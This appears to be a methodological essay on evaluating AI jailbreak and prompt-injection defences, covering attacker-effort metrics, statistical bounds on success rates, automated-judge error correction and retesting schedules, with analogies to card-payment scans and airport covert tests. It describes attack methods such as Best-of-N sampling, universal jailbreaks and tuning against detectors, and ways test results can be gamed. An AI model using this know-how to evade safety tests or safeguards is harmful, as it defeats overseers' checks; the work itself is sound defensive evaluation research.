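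A tester could reduce these problems by having several people attack each model separately and by periodically retesting an old model. If the old model now takes half as long, the attackers have improved. The tester should also report the time with and without known attacks, since a criminal can look those up too. Even then, the hours measure only how hard it is to make the model comply. The institute points out that the model's reply may still be inaccurate or too difficult for a novice to use.

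In February 2026 the AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks of the best-defended systems. Automation makes the number of hours needed to break a system harder to interpret, because an expert may spend weeks building a tool that then breaks each new model with little human work. Evaluators should report the time to build the tool separately from the time to use it.

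The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, adds that the institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. This may be a sign of progress, because requests outside biology had often taken only minutes before, but the comparison is uncertain because the article does not report whether the six hours produced a universal jailbreak. The result is not a decline from the earlier seven hours, since that test concerned biology.

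### Measuring safeguards in dollars

FAR.AI's comparison of four leading models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, measures an attacker's effort as the estimated cost of jailbreaking each model reliably enough to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The costs differed more than a hundredfold between the weakest model and the strongest. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

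A price covers both human work and computing, so it can still be useful when attackers automate. Customers and regulators can also relate it more easily to a particular threat. But it depends on assumptions about wages and computing costs, which the tester should publish with the result.

Such a figure also covers only the attacks that the tester tried. In August 2026, AI Frontiers mentioned a universal jailbreak that had got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. This doesn't necessarily contradict FAR.AI's results, because the jailbreak may have cost more than $14,000 or used a method that FAR.AI hadn't tried. If it turned out to have cost $500, the estimate would have been far too high, though FAR.AI could still have run its tests correctly.

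### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Both Athalye and colleagues and Nasr and colleagues refuse to limit the attacker's computing power artificially. Athalye and colleagues say that if two defences are equally easy to fool, but an attack takes one second on one and ten seconds on the other, the one that takes longer to attack is no more robust. Nasr and colleagues accept that some systems, such as good encryption, are secure because breaking them would take more computing power than anyone has, but they do not think a defence that can be broken in a few days on rented processors is secure in this way.

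A vendor could fairly object that its customers don't face attackers with unlimited time and skill. Most people who try a jailbreak give up quickly, and few are experts. The experiments may also have given the attacker unrealistic advantages. A company that monitors its product might close an account long before the 800th query. The search against the detectors also used their confidence scores, which someone hiding instructions in a web page would not normally see.

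This objection is partly right. Seven hours of expert work will deter many people who would have spent ten minutes. The AI Security Institute argues that even a temporary obstacle is valuable because it gives governments and other defenders time to prepare before a dangerous capability becomes cheap and widely available. The point about monitoring is weaker for detectors that anyone can download, since an attacker can practise on a private copy and send only the finished attack.

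But a vendor that relies on the attacker's limits should state them. "Blocks 99% of attacks" includes no limit, so a tester is entitled to use everything available. If the vendor means "will stop a casual user for an afternoon", it can say so, and the tester can use a matching budget. Athalye and colleagues' example reads differently under such a claim, because having to spend seven hours instead of ten minutes may make a practical difference to an attacker, even though ten seconds instead of one does not.

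The claim also has to separate the cost of finding an attack from the cost of repeating it. If an expert charges $200 an hour, a jailbreak that takes seven hours to find costs $1,400. If the expert posts it online and 1,000 people copy it, the cost of finding it averages $1.40 per person, and it stays that low until the vendor blocks the method. The seven hours of work slow later attackers only if each of them has to repeat it.

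For the invented filter, a claim that states the testers' time and budget might read: "Three experienced testers who knew how the filter worked, with 100 hours each and $5,000 for computing, found no method that got more than 10% of new forbidden requests through." An outsider who found such a method after 1,000 hours would not refute this claim, but one with similar skills who found it in 20 hours would give customers good reason to doubt that the original testers had tried hard enough.

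## How many trials are needed and what the counts show

If every attack in a test fails, the tester still can't report a success rate of zero, because the attacks may work too rarely for a test of that length to show it. The tester can calculate how high the true rate could be, based on how many attempts they made, how independent the attempts were and how often the scoring was wrong.

### What a clean test allows

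Assume that every attack on the invented filter has the same chance p of getting through and that no attempt affects another. One attack fails with probability 1 − p, so n attacks all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. A clean test rules out any p that would make this probability very small. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, which gives a 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

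The bound for 300 attempts is 0.99%, which the first section rounded to 1%. Above about 30 attempts, 3/n approximates the bound well, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The tester needs about 3,000 clean attempts to lower the bound to 0.1%.

The bound is the highest rate that the test has not ruled out, and the true rate may be far lower. A similar calculation gives an upper bound when some attacks succeed. The filter company counted ten successes in 1,000 attempts, so its best estimate is 1% and the upper bound is about 1.7%.

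### Supporting "over 99% blocked"

To support a claim that a filter blocks over 99% of attacks, a test has to bring the upper bound on the success rate below 1%. Without any successes this takes 299 attempts, since 0.99^299 is just under 0.05. If one attack gets through, the tester has to add the probability of exactly one success:

0.99^n + n × 0.01 × 0.99^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

The smallest n that satisfies this is 473. The table continues the calculation and adds the chance that a filter which really blocks 99.5% of attacks would pass each test.

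| Successful attacks allowed | Attempts needed | Chance that a 99.5% filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 22% |
| 1 | 473 | 32% |
| 2 | 628 | 39% |
| 5 | 1,049 | 57% |

The smallest test is cheap, but good products often fail it. A filter that lets through only half as many attacks as the claim allows would fail nearly four times in five. A vendor confident in its product therefore has a reason to pay for a longer test.

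An observed block rate above 99% is not enough to show that a filter's true rate is above 99%. Suppose a filter blocks 995 of 1,000 attacks, an observed rate of 99.5%. A filter that really let through 1% of attacks would do at least this well about 7% of the time. With five successful attacks, it takes at least 1,049 attempts to show a true block rate above 99% at 95% confidence.

These figures also assume that the tester fixed the number of attempts in advance and reported every run. A filter that lets through exactly 1% of attempts has about a 5% chance of blocking all 299 attempts in a run. A company that can repeat the test and publish only a run with no failures has a better than even chance of getting one within 14 runs.

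Anthropic claimed "over 99%" for Claude Fable 5's new classifier but didn't report the number of trials, so readers can't calculate a bound. If the classifier had blocked all of 100 attempts, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 3%.

### What happens when attackers keep trying

If each attempt has an independent 0.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.001)^K, which is 63% for 1,000 attempts.

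Published success rates often hide the effect of repeated attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported success rates of 89% and 31% for two jailbreak methods on one of Meta's Llama 2 models. The study generated 392 replies to each forbidden request with the first method and picked the most promising one, but generated only one reply with the second. Even a request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies, so the comparison does not show that the first method is better.

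Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without any jailbreak, 50 times each and with a lot of randomness in its replies. For 83% of the requests, their automated scorer counted at least one reply as a success. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on the same model. The two figures are only roughly comparable because the studies used different scorers, but anyone who claims a new jailbreak should first show that it works better than repeating the unaltered request.

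The effect of repeating a request depends on how the chance of success varies between requests, as well as on the average. An average of 0.1% could mean that every request has a 0.1% chance each time, or that one request in 1,000 always works and the others never do. In the first case, an attacker who sends the same request 1,000 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. In the second case, repeating a request doesn't help because it either works the first time or never works, but an attacker who sends 1,000 randomly chosen requests still has a 63% chance. A tester should therefore send each request several times and report the results for each request as well as the overall average.

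When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of the model's replies, the average success rate for a single reply stayed at about 20%, except at the highest settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to use such differences to predict failures that a small test would miss. Most of the team worked at Anthropic, whose models they tested. They estimated the probability p that each request would produce harmful information and converted it to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The team fitted this line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended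 it to estimate the score of the worst request in a much larger set.

Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk from 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. This is useful for planning, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a claim such as "over 99%". The forecasts also depend on later requests coming from the same source as the tested ones and on attackers not adapting.

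### A thousand hours without a break

Tests by human experts are usually reported in hours instead of attempts. If breaks happen at a constant rate r per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−rT). When no breaks are found, setting this probability to 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound on r of about 3/T.

SecurityWeek reports that an external bug bounty for Fable 5 lasted over 1,000 hours and produced no universal jailbreak. If the total was exactly 1,000 hours, this result is consistent with a rate of up to three breaks per 1,000 hours. Attackers worldwide who spent 100,000 hours on the model could then find up to 300. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes breaking the model's cybersecurity safeguards as "extremely difficult (though not impossible)", and one break per 333 hours of skilled work would fit that description.

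In practice the rate changes as attackers learn, so the figure of 300 is not a forecast. If nobody can break a safeguard in their first 20 hours, but each person then has a 1% chance of breaking it in every further hour, a hundred testers with ten hours each would never succeed. Ten testers with 100 hours each would use the same 1,000 hours, and five or six of them would probably succeed.

The rate also jumps when somebody publishes a working method, and falls when the vendor blocks the method or closes accounts.

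### Six hundred attempts that count as 62

Many tests combine a few attack templates with a long list of forbidden requests. A template is a fixed wording into which the tester inserts each request. With 20 templates and 30 requests, the tester makes 600 attempts, but these are not independent, because a template that works for one request will probably work for others.

Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if attempts with the same template are no more alike than attempts with different templates, and 1 if each template either always works or always fails. With m attempts per template, each attempt adds its own variation to the total, and also ρ times that variation for each of the m − 1 other attempts with the same template. The variance of the result is therefore larger than it would be for independent attempts by a factor of

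1 + ρ(m − 1),

which survey statisticians call the design effect. For ρ = 0.3 and m = 30 it is 1 + 0.3 × 29 = 9.7. The 600 attempts carry about as much information as 600 / 9.7, or 62, independent ones. If none of them succeeded, the upper bound would be roughly 4.7%, not the 0.5% that 600 independent attempts would give.

Adding more requests per template provides little extra information. If the tester sent 300 requests for each of the 20 templates, the 6,000 attempts would provide only as much information as about 66 independent ones. If the original 600 attempts were instead divided among 200 templates, with three requests each, they would provide as much information as 375 independent attempts. A tester with a fixed budget should therefore add new attack templates before sending more requests for the same ones.

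The value of 0.3 is an illustration, and the tester has to estimate ρ from the results. This is impossible if every attempt failed, because there are no differences between templates to measure. In that case, the cautious choice is to assume ρ = 1 and treat the test as 20 attempts, which gives an upper bound of about 14%. An earlier test in which some attacks succeeded may justify a lower ρ.

If some attacks succeeded, the tester can calculate the error without estimating ρ. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, follows a recommendation from Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024). The evaluator averages the answers to each question, then calculates the error from the differences between those averages. In an attack test, the tester would average the results for each template instead.

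For example, 30 of the 600 attempts might succeed, a rate of 5%. If the attempts are treated as independent, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points. But if all 30 successes came from two templates, each of which worked half the time, the standard error calculated from the template averages is 3.4 points. The measured rate then depends mostly on whether the tester happened to include those two templates.

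Even this method needs enough groups. *GYROval* cites a common minimum of about 50 and warns that tests with 11 to 20 groups can have false positive rates of 8% to 12% instead of the intended 5%. Twenty templates are at the upper end of that 11-to-20 range.

### Correcting for the scorer's mistakes

In a large test, an automated judge usually decides whether each attack succeeded. The judge is a language model that reads the reply and labels it harmful or harmless. Its sensitivity s is the share of real successes it recognises, and its false-positive rate f is the share of failed attacks it wrongly counts as successes.

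If the true success rate is t, the judge will report an average rate of

observed = s × t + f × (1 − t), which rearranges to t = (observed − f) / (s − f).

If a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 3% reports a success rate of 4%, the true rate is (0.04 − 0.03) / (0.90 − 0.03), or about 1.1%. In 1,000 attempts, the judge would flag 40 replies, of which only about ten would be real successes, and it would miss about one more. When real successes are rare, even a small false-positive rate can account for most of the reported successes.

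The correction depends heavily on the false-positive rate, f. The true rate would be 2.3% if f were 2% and zero if f were 4%.

To estimate s and f, people read a random sample of replies without seeing the judge's labels. The share the judge flagged among replies they consider real successes is an estimate of s, and the share it flagged among those they consider failures is an estimate of f. The sample has to include replies that the judge passed as harmless, because otherwise they won't find the successes it missed.

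Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine this correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect disease tests, with a confidence interval that also covers the uncertainty in s and f. Leaving out some small adjustments, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √[ o(1 − o)/n + (1 − t)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + t² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s − f),

where o is the observed rate, n the number of attempts, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of failures and successes that people checked. With 1,000 attempts and 200 checked replies of each kind, the margin is about three percentage points, so the true rate in the example could be anywhere from zero to about 4%. Nearly four-fifths of the variance comes from the uncertainty in f. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a small pilot sample, perhaps ten replies of each kind, and using it to decide which kind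 people should check more of. Here they should check many more failures.

In a test this small, it is simpler for a person to read all 40 replies the judge flagged, which removes the false positives, and then read 300 of the other 960 to look for missed successes. If they find none, up to about seven could remain among the unread replies. Reading these 340 replies gives a much narrower range for these 1,000 attempts than the formula gave with 400 checked replies.

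### How accurate are automated judges?

Recent studies report very different accuracy rates for these judges. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), Llama Guard 3, a widely used judge from Meta, agreed with human readers on 92 of 97 replies (94.8%). All five errors overstated the attacks' success.

This agreement does not give the judge's false-positive rate, which depends on how many of the 97 replies were harmless. If about half were, five errors among them would be a false-positive rate of about 10%. A tester who observed a 4% success rate with such a judge could not tell it from zero. The true success rate is probably lower than the reported one, so these errors are unlikely to make a defence look better than it is.

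*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much worse results. It ran five kinds of attack on four downloadable models and had people label 6,642 replies that one automated judge had flagged as harmful. The labelers considered 78% of them harmless. Four other automated judges, including Llama Guard 3, did only slightly better than guessing on average when given a selection with equal numbers of harmful and harmless replies.

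The two results are compatible, because the second study left out every reply that the first judge had considered harmless. This removed most of the plain refusals, which any judge should get right, and kept the confusing cases, so its judges scored worse than they would have on a random sample of all replies. The result is still a serious warning, because a tester who counts successes relies on the replies that a judge flags.

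The false positives also affected some attacks more than others. The Best-of-N attack tries up to 10,000 random variations of a request and keeps the reply that looks most harmful. The formula for repeated attempts also applies to the judge's mistakes, so with a 1% false-positive rate and independent errors, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one false success. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N appeared to be the most successful attack but was the least successful after correction for false positives.

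Asking several judges to vote did not solve the problem, because they often made the same mistakes. Collecting several flagged replies for each request, instead of stopping at the first, helped more. People also make scoring mistakes, although the researchers agreed with 95% of the 90 hired labellers' assignments that they checked.

Choosing a judge can also involve a trade-off. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that take several messages, compared two judges with human readers. The judge built on a GPT model wrongly flagged far fewer harmless answers than Llama Guard did, but its verdicts matched the human readers' less often overall.

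No correction helps if the requests were harmless. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that an earlier study had used as examples of forbidden political activity. They found that OpenAI's rules clearly prohibited answering one and clearly allowed answering two, while the other seven were borderline. A high success rate on such a list is weak evidence about a safeguard.

### Why each product needs its own check

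A judge's error rates on one product may not apply to another. In an example by Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly. But it makes more false positives on the first system and misses more successes on the second, so the measured success rates are 60% and 46%, and the second system looks safer. In practice, researchers found that two judges often misread a particular kind of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

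Lee and colleagues point out that their correction still works if the new test contains a different mix of successes and failures, as long as s and f stay the same. A tester could then check a judge once and reuse the result, which would save a lot of reading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that reusing the result can give badly wrong estimates when s and f differ between models.

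The correction divides by s − f, a measure of judge quality called Youden's J, so any error in the estimates grows as J shrinks. J is 0.87 in the example above and zero for a judge that guesses. Fiedler had a judge score two models' answers to biology exam questions, and its J was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. In one of his biology comparisons, using the same correction for both models gave a confident result in the wrong direction. In some of his simulations, the shared correction was worse than no correction.

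His experiments concern exam answers, but the problem is probably worse for jailbreaks, since an attack can change the style of the replies as well as their content. The tester should therefore check a sample for each product and each type of attack. This can be difficult for a strong safeguard, because 1,000 attempts may include only about ten real successes. The tester could turn the safeguard off to collect more, but would then have to assume that the judge is equally accurate on those replies.

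### Telling two rounds apart

A tester who measures a 2% success rate in spring and 5% in autumn will want to know whether the protection has become weaker. For a comparison with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a real change (its power), the number of independent attempts in each round is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the normal distribution values for the 5% and the 80%. For p₁ = 0.02 and p₂ = 0.05, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.0671 / 0.0009, or about 585. A slightly more exact version gives about 590.

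With 200 attempts per round, the tester would expect four successes in spring and ten in autumn, but would have only about a 37% chance of detecting the change. The tester would usually find "no significant difference" even though attacks now succeeded two and a half times as often. The tester would need about 3,800 attempts per round to detect a smaller rise, from 2% to 3%.

Correlation between attempts and judge errors both increase the number of attempts needed. With 30 requests per template and ρ = 0.3, the tester needs about 5,700 attempts per round instead of 590, which requires about 190 templates. With the judge from the earlier example and independent attempts, true rates of 2% and 5% would appear as 4.7% and 7.4%. Because the difference is smaller and the background rate is higher, the tester needs about 1,300 attempts per round.

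Running the same attacks in both rounds can reduce the number of attempts needed. In the best case, every attack that worked in spring still works in autumn, so the only changes are attacks that used to fail and now work. The tester can then count only the attacks whose result changed, and about 260 attempts are enough. In practice some attacks will also stop working, which raises the number again. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, can estimate by simulation how many test items are needed when two models' results are paired in this way.

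The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single comparison, so a tester who compares many rounds will get more false alarms.

### Attacks nobody tried

These calculations don't cover methods that the tester didn't think of. The original testers of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke could have made a hundred times as many attempts of the same kind and still reached the same wrong conclusion, with a tighter bound.

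The first formula can be applied to a sample of methods only if the tester drew them at random from all possible methods, including those that nobody has invented yet. No such list exists, so 20 failures from 20 different methods don't establish that at most 14% of methods would work. An attacker also doesn't choose methods at random. If only one method in 10,000 works, the attacker needs to find it only once, and after that the success rate depends only on that method.

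## When to test again, and with what

A careful test gives a figure for one version of a product, on one day, against the attacks the tester knew. Customers may rely on that figure for months afterward. The tester therefore has to decide when to repeat the test, which attacks to reuse and how to tell a real change from luck.

### Why a result expires

Developers can change an AI product by retraining the model, adjusting a classifier, rewriting the standing instructions or connecting a new tool. Any of these can unintentionally weaken a protection. A change can also make an existing weakness more harmful. Suppose a shop's customer-service agent could at first only look up orders, and the shop later lets it pay refunds. A hidden instruction that fooled the agent used to produce a strange reply, but the same instruction can now cost the shop money, even if the agent is no easier to fool.

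*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) proposes limiting every finding to the version, components and uses that the evaluator examined, and reassessing a model whenever the developer releases an update. Repeating the full test after every update could take a tester all year, so it is more practical to rerun the parts that the change could affect. After a new classifier is added, the tester repeats the jailbreaks and the harmless requests. After a new tool is added, the tester tries prompt injections aimed at that tool. A new model is a reason to repeat the whole test.

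Attackers also learn new attacks while the product stays the same. Owners of DDR4 memory would not have found out from any change log that newer attack patterns could flip its bits.

### Fixed dates, triggers and monitoring

The payment-card industry has long required repeat tests. Online shops that handle card data must pass regular scans, in which an outside company's software searches their websites for known weaknesses. The PCI Security Standards Council, which sets the industry's rules, allows at most 90 days between scans and requires an extra one after any significant change, according to its *For vulnerability scans, what is meant by "quarterly"?*. A shop passes once it has fixed every weakness that scores above 3.9 on a ten-point severity scale, as the council's *Vulnerability Management for PCI DSS* explains. The council's standard also calls for a penetration test, in which testers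 try to exploit weaknesses instead of only listing them. WithPCI's *11.4.2 Internal penetration testing is performed*, an unofficial copy of the text, gives the minimum as once every 12 months and after any significant upgrade.

Testing on fixed dates doesn't depend on anyone telling the tester about a change. It also shows when attacks have improved, even if the product hasn't changed. But a vendor who knows the dates can prepare for them, or loosen a filter the day after a test and have nearly three months before the next one.

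Testing after a change means testing when a failure is most likely, but the tester has to hear about the change, and somebody has to decide which changes are "significant". Testers can use daily identity checks, like those Chauvin and colleagues ran, to trigger tests without relying on the vendor's announcements. A newly published jailbreak or a real attack on a similar product should also trigger a test.

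In continuous monitoring, a program sends a few known attacks every day. This costs very little and can reveal a sudden failure within a day or two. But it rarely tries anything new, it repeatedly shows the vendor the same attacks, and it makes so many comparisons that some will look alarming by chance. A sensible schedule combines a cheap automated run every day or month, a much harder test every few months, and extra tests after changes and incidents.

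### How long a failure goes unnoticed

Suppose the tester runs a round every T days, and each round has a chance d of finding a failure that already exists. If the failure begins at a random moment, the next round is on average T/2 days away. The tester needs 1/d rounds on average to find the failure, so after the first round there are on average 1/d − 1 more, T days apart. The mean detection delay, the time between the failure and the test that reveals it, is therefore

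T/2 + T(1/d − 1) = T(1/d − 1/2).

With a round every 90 days, the delay is 55 days if d is 0.9 and 135 days if d is 0.5. Running the weaker test twice as often would cut its delay to about 68 days. To match the stronger test's 55 days, the tester would have to run the weaker one every 37 days, about two and a half times as often. If the budget allows only one improvement, a better test may be worth more than more frequent testing.

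A vendor can exploit a predictable schedule to delay detection. If the vendor always loosens the filter just after a round, the mean delay is T/d, or 100 days for the stronger test. The tester can remove this advantage by choosing a random day in each quarter. The gaps between rounds then vary, which adds only about a week to the delay for failures that begin at random moments.

Even an excellent test finds failures late if it is run rarely. Roth (2016), in *Frustrated Travelers*, counted eight undercover audits of US airport screening since 2004, or about one every 18 months. If a failure could have been found only by these audits, and each had a 95% chance of finding it, the mean time from the start of the failure to its detection would have been about ten months.

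### How good are the scans?

Testers tend to guess the formula's value for d, but Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) measured it in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*. They built an online shop with 35 planted flaws, 29 of which a remote scan should be able to find, and, as ordinary customers, ordered scans from six services.

The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found seven. A higher price did not guarantee a better scan. The most expensive service cost $2,995 a year and found 17 flaws, while one that cost $250 found 16. The researchers then fixed only what each service required and ordered another scan. All six services certified the shop, even though between seven and 25 detectable flaws remained.

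If d is 21/29, quarterly scans have a mean delay of about 79 days. If d is 7/29, the mean delay is about 328 days. Both figures are too optimistic because the formula assumes that each new scan has the same chance of finding a flaw that earlier scans missed. No service found either of the planted SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker slip database commands into a login form. The same scan would presumably miss them again next quarter, so d is zero for these flaws and more frequent scans would not find them. When the researchers checked 1,203 real online shops with their own scanner, 86% had at least one violation that should have disqualified them from holding a certificate.

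A tester can apply the same method to AI by taking a downloadable model with its own classifier, weakening the protection in ten different ways and having a colleague run the normal test round without knowing what changed. If the colleague finds seven of the ten faults, d is roughly 0.7 for faults of that kind. The three missed faults are more useful than this estimate because the tester can use them to decide which attacks to add.

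### What to put in a round

A round that only repeats old attacks will miss new ones, and a round of only new attacks cannot be compared with the last. Each round should therefore contain:

- a regression set, meaning attacks kept unchanged from one round to the next, to detect whether an old weakness has returned;
- newly built adaptive attacks, tuned against the current version;
- a batch of attacks from a secret reserve, to detect whether the developer has tuned the product to the regression set;
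- harmless requests, to detect whether the product now blocks more legitimate use.

Some of the runs should be unannounced.

Developers can unintentionally tune a product to a known test by training its classifier on attacks from their logs. To avoid this, *GuardVal* (2025) generates new test attacks for each model, and it lists uncontaminated data as one of three requirements for a sound jailbreak test. New attacks solve the contamination problem, but if their difficulty varies between rounds, scores will change even when the product stays the same.

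A secret reserve of attacks deals with both problems. The tester writes, say, 550 attacks in the same way and divides them at random into a regression set of 150 and four batches of 100, one for each quarter. Each batch stays secret until the tester uses it. After that, the vendor can read it in the logs, so it can't serve as a secret test again. Because the split is random, the regression set and each batch should be about equally hard to block. If 2 of the 150 regression attacks and 12 of the 100 new ones work in autumn, the vendor has probably fixed the known attacks and little else.

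Payment-card scanners may have had a similar problem. To be approved, a scanning company has to pass a trial on a test site that the Council supervises. The four approved services that Rahaman and colleagues tested had all passed this trial, but they found only 16 to 21 of the 29 flaws on an unfamiliar site. Passing the trial did not predict success elsewhere, though the trial may have covered different flaws.

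### When the people under test know

Airport screening provides the best evidence for unannounced tests. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers at US airports, has its staff carry fake bombs and guns through checkpoints. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) compared results from two groups of testers who ran the same scenarios, one from TSA headquarters and one from the local airport. In each of three half-year periods, checkpoint screeners caught more of the local testers' items than of the headquarters testers'.

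GAO's staff watched some of the local tests and saw likely reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint during the test. At another, a screener said colleagues often recognised a test because the testers always used the same bag. A second headquarters office avoided these problems by testing several checkpoints at once and then leaving the airport, because it knew word would spread. Someone testing an AI system can do much the same by sending the attacks from several ordinary accounts within a few hours, before the developer can react to the first ones.

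A leak can spoil a whole series of tests. In April 2006, undercover auditors from the Department of Homeland Security's Inspector General were at the third of 14 airports when TSA emailed a warning to 388 of its staff. The message described the auditors' methods and one of the testers. A TSA official recalled it within 14 minutes, but at least 187 people had received it, some at airports not yet tested. DHS OIG's *Investigation Concerning TSA's Compromise of Covert Testing Methods* (2009) mainly criticizes the failure to tell the auditors, who could have changed their testers and methods for the remaining 11 airports. TSA replied that the warning had started with airport police and that nothing proved it had affected the tests. That may be true, but the auditors could no longer compare the early airports with the later ones.

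### Comparing one year with another

The most famous airport result comes from Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), who reported in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports* that screeners had failed 67 of 70 tests, or about 96%. The figure came from officials briefed on the results, and the government has never published it. Roth (2015), in *Discussing the Transportation Security Administration's Efforts to Address Inspector General Findings*, could tell the Senate only that his auditors had tested eight airports and that the results were "disappointing and troubling" at all of them. He added that the testers had no special knowledge or training. This matters because a former head of TSA had dismissed earlier failures by calling the agency's own testers "super terrorists" who knew exactly which weaknesses to exploit.

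The auditors repeated the exercise in 2017. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) cite a source who said that screening had failed more than half the time and that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark".

The fall from 96% to 80% may mean that screeners improved, or that the auditors chose items that were easier to find. Luck would be an unlikely explanation if the auditors ran 70 tests in 2017 too, but the public doesn't know how many they ran, or whether they hid the same items in the same way. The checked-baggage tests allow a firmer conclusion because the auditors themselves compared the two rounds. Roth told the Senate that TSA had not improved since 2009, despite spending over $550 million in between.

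### Old and new attacks on old and new systems

The tester runs both sets of attacks on both versions of the product to distinguish the effect of a better defence from that of better attackers. The figures in this invented example are the shares of attacks that succeeded against the spring and autumn versions of two products.

| Product and attacks | Spring version | Autumn version |
|---|---|---|
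| Product A, spring attacks | 10% | 4% |
| Product A, autumn attacks | 30% | 12% |
| Product B, spring attacks | 10% | 1% |
| Product B, autumn attacks | 30% | 29% |

Product A's defence improved: reading across each row shows that the autumn version let through 60% fewer of the same attacks. The attackers also became three times as effective, as each column shows. A tester who used only each season's own attacks would therefore see the success rate rise from 10% to 12%, and might conclude that the defence had become slightly weaker.

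Rerunning only the spring attacks would make Product B look better than Product A, since it now stops 99% of them. But Product B has hardly improved against the autumn attacks, because its developer fixed only the spring attacks, while Product A's developer improved the defence itself.

The spring attacks are biased in favor of the autumn version, because the tester tuned them against the spring version and they should do worse on any other. The autumn attacks have the opposite bias. Product A improved on both rows, so neither bias can explain its improvement. If only one row shows an improvement, the tester can tune new attacks against the old version too, with the same budget.

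The Rowhammer results fill three of the four cells for memory: old attacks on DDR3, old attacks on DDR4 and new attacks on DDR4. The second result shows that the protection in DDR4 stopped the attacks its designers knew about, though the samples were too different for an exact comparison. From the first and third results alone, the protection would seem to have done nothing.

This method works only if the old version is still available. Anyone can keep a copy of a downloadable model, but a hosted product, including its classifiers and instructions, disappears when its developer replaces it. The tester should therefore ask for a contract that requires the developer to keep each version available to testers for at least two rounds. Without one, the tester can include an unchanged downloadable model in every round. A higher success rate against this model means the attacks have improved.

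Few AI tests from 2025 and 2026 come close to this design. When the AI Security Institute compared the expert time needed to break two leading systems, it used a different attack on each. Trying the newer attack on the older system would have filled one of the missing cells. Mercor retested a single product, Claude Fable 5, after its classifier changed, but it measured useful work, not resistance to attack. CAISI tested the safeguards before and after that change, but the public has only Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion.

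The test itself can change too. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) succeeds version 0.5 and adds a complete procedure for running, grading and reporting the tests. A product's scores on two versions of a benchmark may differ only because the procedure changed. A tester who changes the procedure should run both the old and new procedures once on the same product, to measure how much of the difference comes from the change.

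### False alarms

If each of 12 monthly tests has a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. If the tester checks five kinds of attack separately each month, that makes 60 comparisons a year, and the chance rises to 95%. A developer who has investigated several false alarms may ignore later ones.

The tester could use a stricter limit. A false-alarm rate of 0.4% per month brings the chance of any false alarm in the year back to about 5%, but the test will miss more real failures unless the tester makes it longer.

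Another remedy is to repeat the test immediately after an alarm, with new attempts, and to act only if the second result is also significant. Both results will be false alarms in only 0.25% of months, or about 3% of years. But if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real failure, both will detect it only 64% of the time. For monthly tests, this lengthens the mean detection delay from about 23 days to 32. The extra delay is usually acceptable for a small rise in the success rate, but not for an attack that can empty a bank account. In that case, the tester should warn the developer after the first result and then repeat the test.

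Testers can also cause false alarms by checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one. If they apply an ordinary 5% test at five equally spaced points in the planned attempts, the false-alarm rate rises to about 14%. Sequential methods correct for these repeated checks. The best known, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, compares how well two possible success rates fit the results after every attempt.

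Suppose an attack success rate of 2% is acceptable and 5% is not. The tester starts with a score of 1. After each successful attack they multiply it by 0.05/0.02, or 2.5, and after each failed attack by 0.95/0.98, or about 0.97. If the score reaches 16, they raise the alarm. If it falls below 0.21, they stop and accept the product. These limits give a false-alarm rate of about 5% and an 80% chance of detecting a true rate of 5%. Four successes in a row at the start would end the test, and so would 51 failures in a row. On average the test takes roughly 110 to 140 independent attempts, while a test of fixed length would need about 190.

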